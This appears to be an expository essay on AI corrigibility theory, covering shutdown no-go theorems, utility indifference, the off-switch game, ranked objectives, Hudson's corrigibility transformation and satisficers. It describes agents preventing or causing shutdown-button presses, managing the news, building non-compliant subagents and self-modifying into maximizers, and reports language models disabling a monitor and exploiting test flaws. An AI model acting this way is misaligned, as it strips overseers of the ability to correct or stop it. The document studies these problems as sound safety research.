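# Replacing the utility maximizer with policies or dispositions to avoid no-go theorems about agents

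## Utility maximizers, policies and dispositions

A no-go theorem about artificial agents is a proof that agents meeting certain conditions cannot have, or will tend to lack, some property people want. Several of these theorems concern expected utility maximizers, agents that pick the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Under assumptions that vary by theorem, such an agent will tend to resist shutdown, gather power or exploit flaws in the goal its designers gave it.

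A common reply to the no-go theorems is that nobody has to build a utility maximizer. Researchers have proposed agents that settle for a good-enough option, agents that sample from trusted human behaviour, trained systems that stay close to a reference, agents with a standing tendency to accept correction, and agents whose learned values depend on context. Each proposal drops an assumption of a no-go theorem. The theorem may then no longer apply, or the same problem may reappear elsewhere in the design.

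How much the reply achieves depends on what "maximizer" means, and people on both sides have used the word loosely. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* rejects a common argument with two steps. The first is that useful AIs will not be exploitable, so they will be utility maximizers. The second is that utility maximizers are frightening because they lack side constraints, care about the long-term future without limit and are eager to acquire resources. "Maximizer" may not mean the same thing in both steps.

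### Expected utility and its axioms

Expected utility theory ranks acts when the agent does not know which state of the world obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose that staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 7, and a soaking is worth 0. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

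EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*).

If the chance of rain is 40%, bringing the umbrella scores 7 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the maximizer brings it. If the chance is 20%, leaving it scores 8, so the maximizer leaves it at home.

The numbers need some justification, and the standard one comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They began with an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities over outcomes, and imposed four axioms:

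- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third lottery does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

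An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that this result is an "if and only if", so an agent whose preferences violate even one axiom cannot be represented this way.

The utility function here is a compact record of the agent's preferences. The theorem does not require the agent to store it or calculate with it. The axioms also do not specify what counts as an outcome, which could be the amount of money in a bank account next Tuesday or the complete history of the universe, including every action the agent ever took.

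### Policies and dispositions

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history of observations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, write it as a function from sequences of past actions and observations to probability distributions over the next action. A simple thermostat's policy is to heat if the room is colder than the setting and not to heat otherwise. This policy is stationary, since it depends only on the present state. If the thermostat also must not switch on twice within ten minutes, its policy has to depend on some of the past.

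A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, described without saying what it is for. For example, someone disposed to keep promises does what he promised when the time comes, even if something better has come up since. This description leaves open what he does on a free afternoon, whereas a policy would have to specify what he does then and at all other times.

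Neither description mentions a goal, which appeals to anyone trying to avoid theorems about goals, but neither rules one out. The promise-keeper may care about promises as such, or he may care about his reputation and know that breaking promises would damage it. The two motives produce the same behaviour until he can break a promise and be sure that nobody will find out. The thermostat is ambiguous in a milder way, because its behaviour can be described as either a reflex or an aim. Orseau and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, point out that "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

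### Every policy maximizes something

The ambiguity is general, and it threatens to make "it is not a maximizer" an empty claim. For example, an agent might have an apple and two possible actions, Keep and Swap, where Swap exchanges an apple for a banana, or the reverse, for one cent. If the agent acts twice and its policy is always to swap, it ends up with the apple it began with and two cents less, which seems irrational. But the agent maximizes a utility function that gives one point for each action that matches its policy and nothing for any other action.

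| First action | Second action | Utility of the history | Holdings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0 | apple |
| Keep | Swap | 1 | banana, one cent poorer |
| Swap | Keep | 1 | banana, one cent poorer |
| Swap | Swap | 2 | apple, two cents poorer |

Swapping twice earns the most points available. By this measure the agent is a perfect maximizer.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any policy can be described as maximizing some utility function. If the utility of taking action *a* after history *h* is 1 when the policy would take *a* there, and 0 otherwise, the policy maximizes that utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with the agent being coherent, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history highest.

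Giving the agent a point for each action that matches its policy can fail when an action prolongs the game. If keeping the apple once added a hundred rounds, the agent would have a reason to deviate now and collect more points later. Subtracting a point for each deviation instead avoids the problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) does this for Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by its actions and collects rewards. The reward is 0 for any action that the policy sometimes takes in a given state, and −1 for any action that it never takes there. The policy then scores 0, the highest possible score. If the policy is deterministic, it is also the only optimal one. If the policy tosses a coin between Keep and Swap, every action gets a reward of 0, so the agent counts as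 a maximizer that is indifferent to what it does.

The axioms constrain preferences over a list of outcomes but don't determine what goes on the list, so an apparent violation can be removed by lengthening it. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana and then pays to swap back seems to have circular preferences. The circle disappears if "an apple after two swaps" is a different outcome from "an apple that was never swapped". If outcomes are distinguished finely enough, no sequence of choices can show a violation of transitivity.

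On the widest reading, every possible agent maximizes some utility function, so it is false to answer a no-go theorem with "my agent does not maximize any utility function". On the same reading, the warning that any sufficiently intelligent system will look like a utility maximizer does not yet give a reason for alarm, since a rock will look like one too. Shah was responding to that warning. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximizing some utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as sound, and its only objection is that the argument overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. That assessment seems about right. The argument shows that the axioms alone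 give no reason to expect goal-directed machines, but it leaves plenty of room for other reasons.

### What gives the word content

Calling an agent a utility maximizer rules out some behavior only if the allowed utility functions are restricted. Letting utility depend only on outcomes, and not on the route by which the agent reaches them, already rules out a good deal. *A simple toy coherence theorem* proves this for a deterministic world in which only the state at some final time has value. For example, an agent can move between a kitchen and a study at every step, but its policy is always to stay put. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there although it could have reached the study, so the policy is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the study. If it starts in the study, the study must likewise be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The policy is therefore optimal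 only if the rooms have equal value, which means the agent doesn't care where it ends up. The theorem shows that the same is true of exactly those policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states in this way.

The result depends on setting all earlier rewards to zero. If those rewards can be chosen freely, every policy is again optimal for some reward function. The result also assumes that the agent knows its present state, and the proof fails without that assumption. Still, it shows that the reply to the no-go theorems can be true. An agent that stays in whichever room it finds itself in does not maximize anything about its final location, yet it is not obviously defective.

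However, restricting utility functions to outcomes doesn't by itself rule out the fruit-swapper as a utility maximizer. A utility function over final holdings can still fit its behaviour if having less money counts as better. To show that the agent isn't maximizing utility, we have to specify beforehand that more money is better than less. Keeping twice then beats swapping twice, because it leaves the agent with the same apple and two more cents. Every agent counted as a utility maximizer before because we could choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour.

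Simplicity does similar work when nobody has named a goal in advance. Shah's utility function cannot be written down without writing down the policy inside it, so it is never a shorter description than the policy itself. Compare AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Orseau and colleagues observe that its policy network is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" fits on one line and predicts a great deal. They turn the comparison into a calculation. An observer gives equal prior probability to the hypotheses that a system is an agent, which plans towards some goal with occasional errors, and that it is a device, which maps inputs to outputs directly. The observed behaviour then shifts the odds by Bayes' rule:

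P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent hypotheses and the device hypotheses, weighted by their priors, gave to what the system did. In one version of the theory, a goal or mechanism that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. They tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Some of its paths came out as the work of an agent heading for a balloon, and others as the work of a device reacting to whatever cell lay in front of it.

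Whether a system counts as an agent does depend on the standard the observer uses. Orseau and colleagues considered a prior that also penalizes slow computation, but noticed that it didn't penalize agent hypotheses for the computation used in planning, so everything might look like an agent. To offset this advantage, they suggested weighting goals by 2^−2ℓ instead. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this sort of difficulty is general. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further standard, and they argue that the choice of standard is arbitrary. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes the utility function as an input and compares a policy with more or less noisy optimizers of that function.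 *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects both to measuring goal-directedness from behaviour and to searching for goals in a model's internal states, and concludes that no objective measurement is possible.

This dispute has limited bearing on judging replies to no-go theorems, because each theorem specifies a class of agents and what they value. "Not a maximizer" can therefore mean that the agent maximizes no utility function of the kind the theorem covers. Below, "maximizer" without qualification means an agent that maximizes a fairly simple utility function over outcomes, fixed before anyone looks at its behaviour.

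### Four questions for any replacement

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) suggests a way to check a reply that has definite content. Its theorems give conditions under which an agent will tend to interfere with its own shutdown button. Thornley proposes taking each condition in turn and asking whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. Extending the method to other theorems gives four questions.

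1. Which premise does the proposal drop? "It is only a policy" drops nothing, since maximizers have policies too. A proposal has to name the condition that fails, for instance that the agent always takes the best option it can find, or that its preferences are complete.

2. Has anyone proved a version of the theorem for the new model? Escaping one proof is a weak guarantee, because a premise may have been there only to make the mathematics easier. Thornley notes that the earlier shutdown theorems dealt with agents representable as expected utility maximizers, and that his own apply to a wider class. An agent can therefore break one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still be within reach of a shutdown theorem.

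3. Does the agent, or the process that trains it, have a reason to turn it back into a maximizer? Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers Shah along these lines: even if coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, there may be pressure in one direction. Training that scores final holdings would soon eliminate the fruit-swapper. An agent able to modify itself might do the same job from within. A commenter in *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* suggests that maximizers may be close to stable under self-reflection and self-modification, and that any alternative will probably have to deal with this. How strong the pressure is depends on what the training rewards and on what the agent cares about to begin with, so it needs an argument in each case.

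4. Has the difficulty moved into something that a designer must still choose or verify? *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains a clear example. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its users would wish, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. If H is not empty, an optimal agent will behave well with certainty. The proof is correct, and it leaves the designers with the task of specifying H, or of training a reward model that recognizes its members in situations nobody has labelled. Dispositions raise the same issue in a different form. A designer who wants a machine that keeps its promises must decide which promises it should refuse to make, and then find out whether it would keep the others when nobody is checking.

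## The shutdown theorems and repairs that keep the utility maximizer

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. A utility maximizer therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analyzed this remedy in a model small enough to check by hand.

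### One button, three steps

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by the people responsible for it. Shutdown is the crudest kind of correction, so they used it as a test case. In their model, the agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers then press a shutdown button, and takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

The programmers have two utility functions. U_N is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function whose maximizer meets five desiderata:

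1. It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S after a press. Shutting down after a press then gives a fixed utility *s* and carrying on gives less, so the agent shuts down. Whether it leaves the button alone beforehand depends on the size of *s*.

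Suppose the default action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, and the programmers press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can instead give up 1 unit of utility to lower the probability of a press to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. It loses that unit only if the button stays unpressed, because after a press it gets *s* whatever it did before.

| First action | Chance of a press | Value if unpressed | Expected utility |
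|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5*s* |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1*s* |
| Cause | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9*s* |

The agent prevents the button press when *s* is below 7.75, causes it when *s* is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone in between. If the programmers set *s* to 0, perhaps because a machine that is off achieves nothing, preventing the press scores 8.1 and leaving the button alone scores 5.

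Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds always exist. Their Theorem 1 covers any action that lowers the chance of a press at some cost in U_N: if *s* is low enough, the agent prefers that action to the default. Theorem 2 is the mirror image for actions that raise the chance of a press. The proof compares a gain with a loss. Let *v* be the value of the preventing action if the button stays unpressed, χ its cost, δ the amount by which it raises the chance of no press, and *q* the chance of no press under the default. Prevention gains δ(*v* − *s*) and loses *q*χ, so it pays whenever

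*s* < *v* − *q*χ/δ.

In the example this is 9 − 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 7.75.

Too high a payoff for shutdown may be as dangerous as one that is too low, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), however, describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to build an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off, so not everyone regards a wish for shutdown as a defect.

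The safe window exists only because the agent loses utility by manipulating. If it loses χ, the window runs from 10 − 2.25χ to 10 + 0.25χ. When χ is 0.1, the window runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and when χ is 0, only the value 10 is safe. More capable agents will presumably find ways to manipulate that lose them less utility, which would narrow the window.

Soares and colleagues therefore set *s* equal to the most the agent could get without a press, which is 10 here. But this amount can change while the agent runs. If the agent discovers an opportunity that makes the default worth 20, the window moves to between 17.75 and 20.25 (at a cost of 1), and an agent with *s* = 10 will give up utility to prevent a press. If the default's value instead falls to 5, the upper threshold falls to 5.25, and the same agent will give up utility to cause a press.

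### Thornley's theorems

The button example assumes an expected utility maximizer. Thornley assumes less. The agent in his First Theorem can choose Prevent, Leave or Cause, in order of increasing chance of a press, and it shuts down immediately after a press. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, and has no effect on what would happen after a press or without one. The theorem has six conditions:

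- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to manipulate the button, it is indifferent between them.
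- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent does not care if probability moves between prospects that it ranks as equally good.
- Transitivity: the same condition as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X rather than Y to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers its prospects without a press to its prospects after one, and Cause if it has the opposite preference. The proof relies on the agent not minding having manipulated the button. Its three actions therefore differ only in how they divide probability between the same two prospects, and Better Chances determines which it chooses. This corresponds to free manipulation in the button example, where any *s* other than 10 leads the agent to interfere.

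An agent without a preference about the button escapes this theorem, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be in that position. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y. Thornley's illustration is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer whenever two histories are equally long. Take six short histories, with 0 to 5 facts, and six long ones with the same numbers. Each short history can tie with at most one long history. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long history, at most 6 are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about how long it runs. (Completeness is one more premise that a designer could drop, and Thornley has been exploring this.)

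In practice manipulation takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. Thornley's Third Theorem is about agents patient enough to give up some utility now for more later. It keeps the assumptions of the Second Theorem and adds Pareto Indifference, the assumption that two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. Wherever the agent is patient in this sense, it prefers to sacrifice some earlier utility either to avoid a later shutdown or to cause one.

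Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that once it has found 50 facts, it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after one idle step. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first and then shutting down. It would give up 50 facts to operate for one more step, and a more patient agent would give up more.

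Developers could try to train the agent to be averse to manipulation, so that it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley doubts that this would be enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead the people who would press it, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. Developers would need to know that the aversion covered all of these, and that an unusually good opportunity would not outweigh it. A patient agent might also use resources to look for methods that nobody had trained it to avoid.

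All three theorems derive actions or preferences from stated assumptions, and none proves that a useful agent that accepts shutdown cannot exist. The Third Theorem doesn't even prove that a patient agent will manipulate its button, because it concerns preferences between histories, and the agent may never have an action available that makes the trade.

Some writers overstate these results by leaving out their conditions, which are the part a designer can change. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) credits Thornley with proving that, in a standard decision-theoretic framework, it is impossible to design agents that are both shutdownable and useful. *The Law of Stop* treats the corrigibility results as showing that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*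 (2026) revises the problem statement itself by dropping the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage such a request.

### Utility indifference

A fixed payoff for shutdown goes wrong when the agent's prospects change, so one repair is to let the payoff change with them. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. Normally the AI would try to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed correcting the utility of worlds in which the explosives go off, so that their expected utility always equals that of worlds with the same history but no explosion. The AI then gains nothing by changing the chance of an explosion, and nobody needs to understand its original goal to make the correction.

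Soares and colleagues adapted this to their model by adding a compensation term to U_S after a press. For a first action *a*, the term is

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*].

In the button example, the default is now worth 10 with or without a press, while preventing or causing a press is worth 9 either way. The agent chooses the default, and would even if manipulation lowered its utility by only a thousandth of a unit. If the default's payoff without a press rises to 20, its payoff after a press rises to match. The compensation depends only on the first action, so the agent still shuts down once the programmers press the button. Thornley notes that such an agent violates Option Set Independence.

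However, before anyone presses the button, the compensated agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer that is certain nobody will press it. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines halt when someone presses the button takes a little extra work. The work has no benefit to the agent, because the compensation makes up for any loss. So the agent skips it, however small the effort and however bad the result if the machines keep running.

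It also creates an incentive that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose U_N is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin has an expected utility of 5. But it could first build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10. The compensation makes the expected utility after a press 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, to make the programmers press the button.

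Armstrong recommended tying the explosion to something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay constant. A person who watches the agent and decides whether to press a button is very different, because the agent's behavior can change the probability of a press. Armstrong also warned that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would take great care.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews a later variant called causal indifference, which evaluates utility as if something outside the agent's control had set the instruction, instead of conditioning on the instruction the agent expects. Such an agent prepares for shutdown and avoids building subagents that would ignore a shutdown instruction. But it still has no incentive to keep its overseer properly informed, and an overseer who doesn't know anything is wrong has no reason to press the button.

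### Uncertainty about the goal

Under utility indifference, a press of the shutdown button gives the agent no reason to think it was making a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the press evidence about the agent's own goal. Its robot wants to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan that would give the human an unknown utility U. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, which gives 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

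For example, the robot might think there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. A rational human would allow the plan if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting has an expected value of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

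The robot in the off-switch game remains an expected utility maximizer. It escapes Thornley's First Theorem because, in that theorem, manipulation changes only the chance that the button is pressed. In the off-switch game, manipulation also changes which plans go ahead when there is no press. A robot that waits goes ahead only with good plans, whereas one that disables the switch goes ahead with bad plans too.

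The advantage of waiting depends on how well the human decides. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*, so acting at once is better if *e* is above one third. If the robot learns more and puts the chance of a bad plan at only 2%, it will bypass the switch if her error rate is above about 4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's utility has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. They do not think robots should always defer to humans, and say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

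*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if the human and the AI each observe only part of the situation.

A more serious limit is that the robot must already be trying to maximize the right thing. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers told it to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and will want to find out, but it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging people. More generally, an agent given an inaccurate prior about human values may treat a correction as weak evidence and carry on. Carey and Everitt count this among the known failures of goal uncertainty. It matters because a shutdown button should let people fix errors like a mistaken prior.

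### Ranked objectives

Designers could also give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task, as Benavoli and colleagues do, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading shutdown. This ranking drops von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because the agent would not accept even a tiny chance of evading shutdown in exchange for a better result on the task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses finite weights instead. It begins with a no-go proposition about agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward. The environments contain an off action that yields zero reward forever, a rewire action that replaces all future rewards with a constant more than twice the highest genuine reward, and catastrophic states in which the reward is still positive. An optimal agent refuses to switch off whenever running has positive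 value. It rewires its reward if it can, and it will go through a catastrophe to reach a large enough reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across these environments. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since rewiring is defined to yield more reward than anything else the agent could do.

Nayebi's alternative scores five things separately: waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights large enough for the safety scores to outweigh the task score. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 and every side effect deducts a full point, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 are large enough. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the optimal agent always waits for approval, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and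 only then does as well as it can at the task.

The weighted sum is still a single number, so this agent is a maximizer like the others. It avoids the no-go proposition partly because the one-round game limits what the assistant can do. The assistant can act, wait or switch off, but it cannot rewire its reward, and the rules enforce the human's order to shut down. Waiting for approval protects people only if the overseer pays attention. In Nayebi's example, the overseer approves everything, so a fully corrigible assistant carries out a harmful plan.

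The guarantee for several rounds is weaker. The safety margins have to exceed anything the agent might gain later, which limits the discount factor γ, the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to one now. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 if every side effect carries a penalty of a full point, and lower if the penalty can be smaller. For agents with a higher γ, Nayebi suggests capping rewards.

Nayebi's conditions seem to require even less patience than that. The margin for low impact is smaller than the low-impact weight, which is the smallest of the four safety weights. The margin must also exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all four weights, which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps ahead counts for about an eightieth of a reward now, so Thornley's conflict between patience and shutdown arises again. Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure also has a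 term that grows by a factor of 1/γ with each round, so even small errors in the learned scores can make the bound useless over a long task.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. This includes agents whose values an attacker has overwritten. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually halts, so a general method would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The check is feasible over a fixed, limited number of steps, and Nayebi gives a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for it. The undecidability result does not apply to the ranked design as such. The open problem for that design is measuring honesty, impact and the other ranked quantities accurately enough for the proofs about it to apply to a real system.

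### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lets the agent refuse shutdown, or any other change to its goal, without penalty, so the agent has no reason to give up value to prevent such changes. Hudson then scores each action by the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused, whether or not it actually does, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent considers only the score of its present action.

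In the button example, a press makes no difference to an agent that refuses to shut down, so the default scores 10, and preventing or causing a press scores 9. Accepting shutdown adds a bonus of δ to any action, so the best choice is the default with acceptance, which scores 10 + δ. The agent leaves the button alone and shuts down if someone presses it, and nobody has to find the right value of *s*.

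Hudson proves that the method yields a corrigible goal from any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. Under an assumption about how goals affect the environment, the agent performs as well as the original until the first request for a change. This cleverly avoids the conflict between patience and shutdown. Thornley expected agents without even minimal patience to be of little use. Hudson's agent has no patience, but its score for each action already includes that action's long-run consequences.

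The method requires that the agent can refuse a correction without losing any utility, and it covers only corrections that arrive through designated channels. Hudson also acknowledges that it does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing corrections when prevention loses no utility. In the button example, such prevention ties with the default at 10 + δ. An action worth 10.1 that happens to cut the wire to the button would beat the default, as it would under utility indifference. Hudson adds a penalty for creating subagents that lack the property, but this requires a list of the actions that create them, and he gives no general way to compile one.

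Hudson tested the idea on small simulated agents that had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. They could first detour to a button that disabled the tile. In the two layouts where the tile was active, agents trained with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, close to the rate of requests, compared with 6% and 8% for agents with standard training. Agents that could not refuse shutdown disabled the tile in 62.5% and 80% of runs, much as the button example predicts when the payoff for shutdown is too low.

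Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs, but in only 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. They still exploited the tests in 92% of runs with that goal, because the transformation makes a bad goal easier to correct but doesn't make it better. Hudson tested only instructions in a prompt and leaves training a language model on the transformed reward to future work.

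## Satisficers that accept any good-enough option

All the agents in these repairs, including Hudson's, still take the action with the highest score. A satisficer instead accepts any option whose score reaches a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in 1956 for the way people and firms make decisions. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he described a person who has to search for alternatives, forms an idea of how good an alternative to look for, and takes the first one that is good enough. Classical economics had assumed that decision makers know all their alternatives and can work out the consequences of each.

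For example, someone selling a house may decide to accept the first offer of at least 300,000. A maximizer would weigh the likely gain from waiting for another offer against the cost of waiting, which requires a forecast that few sellers could make. Simon himself analyzed house-selling as a maximizing problem, but he also showed that a seller can search sensibly without solving it.

In Simon's account, people satisfice because they cannot calculate the best option. AI safety researchers borrowed the idea for machines that may well be able to find the best option, hoping they will accept a good-enough one instead. Simon's account fits this purpose badly in one respect, which is that aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. He thought that in the long run the result might even equal optimal choice, once the effort of searching is counted. A satisficer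 meant to stay moderate therefore needs a threshold that does not rise as it succeeds.

### A threshold on expected utility

An expected utility satisficer accepts any action *a* with EU(*a*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is its threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) describes an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it has made and whose threshold is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected utility is 9 and it can stop. It doesn't need to turn the rest of the world into paperclips or keep counting the ones it has.

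In the button example, suppose the payoff for shutting down is 5. A maximizer would prevent the press.

| First action | Expected utility | Threshold 7 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.5 | acceptable | too low |
| Prevent | 8.6 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Cause | 5.4 | too low | too low |

A satisficer with a threshold of 7 may leave the button alone. If the threshold is 8, preventing the press is the only good-enough option, so the satisficer must do it, and the conclusion of the shutdown theorem holds again.

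A threshold of 7 isn't reliably safe either. If the programmers press the button with probability *p* under the default action, that action is worth 10 − 5*p*, which falls below 7 once *p* exceeds 0.6. If prevention still cuts the chance of a press to 0.1, prevention is then the only acceptable action, so the agent is sure to interfere when people are most likely to want it off.

Lowering the threshold makes more actions acceptable without ruling any out. At a threshold of 5, all three actions are acceptable, including causing the button to be pressed. A satisficer accepts whatever a maximizer would do, unless no action meets the threshold. A threshold can therefore permit the agent to leave the button alone, but it can't require this when a maximizer would do something else.

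The agent needs a further rule to choose among several acceptable actions, and several commenters on Armstrong's post complained that the definition doesn't include one. If the agent takes the first acceptable action it finds, as people do in Simon's account, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it picks at random, the agent with a threshold of 7 prevents the press half the time. With many more actions to choose from, the result would depend on how many of the acceptable ones involve interference. A later proof that satisficers tend to seek power starts from this observation.

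### Turning into a maximizer

Armstrong pointed to one acceptable plan in particular. An agent that maximizes U will do at least as well by U, in expectation, as one that satisfices:

E[U | a U-maximizer exists] ≥ E[U | a U-satisficer exists].

Armstrong allowed one exception, a world where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that reaches its threshold. It could carry out the strategy, or rewrite itself as a maximizer and let the maximizer carry it out. Rewriting itself also reaches the threshold, and may be the simpler plan for an agent that can easily modify itself. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers ban every variant of this self-modification.

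The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable, not that the agent will do it, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for a satisficer that can already reach its threshold. But a commenter found a case where the word fits. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines she gets 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9 because it is good enough, so her expected utility is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would decline the 9 to get 10, which would raise her expected utility to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

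Sally could avoid the rewriting by choosing a complete policy before the coin toss instead of judging each offer as it comes. However, the only policy that reaches 9 is to decline the first prize, so she would act like a maximizer anyway. The example depends on a threshold that only the best policy can meet, and with a threshold of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is.

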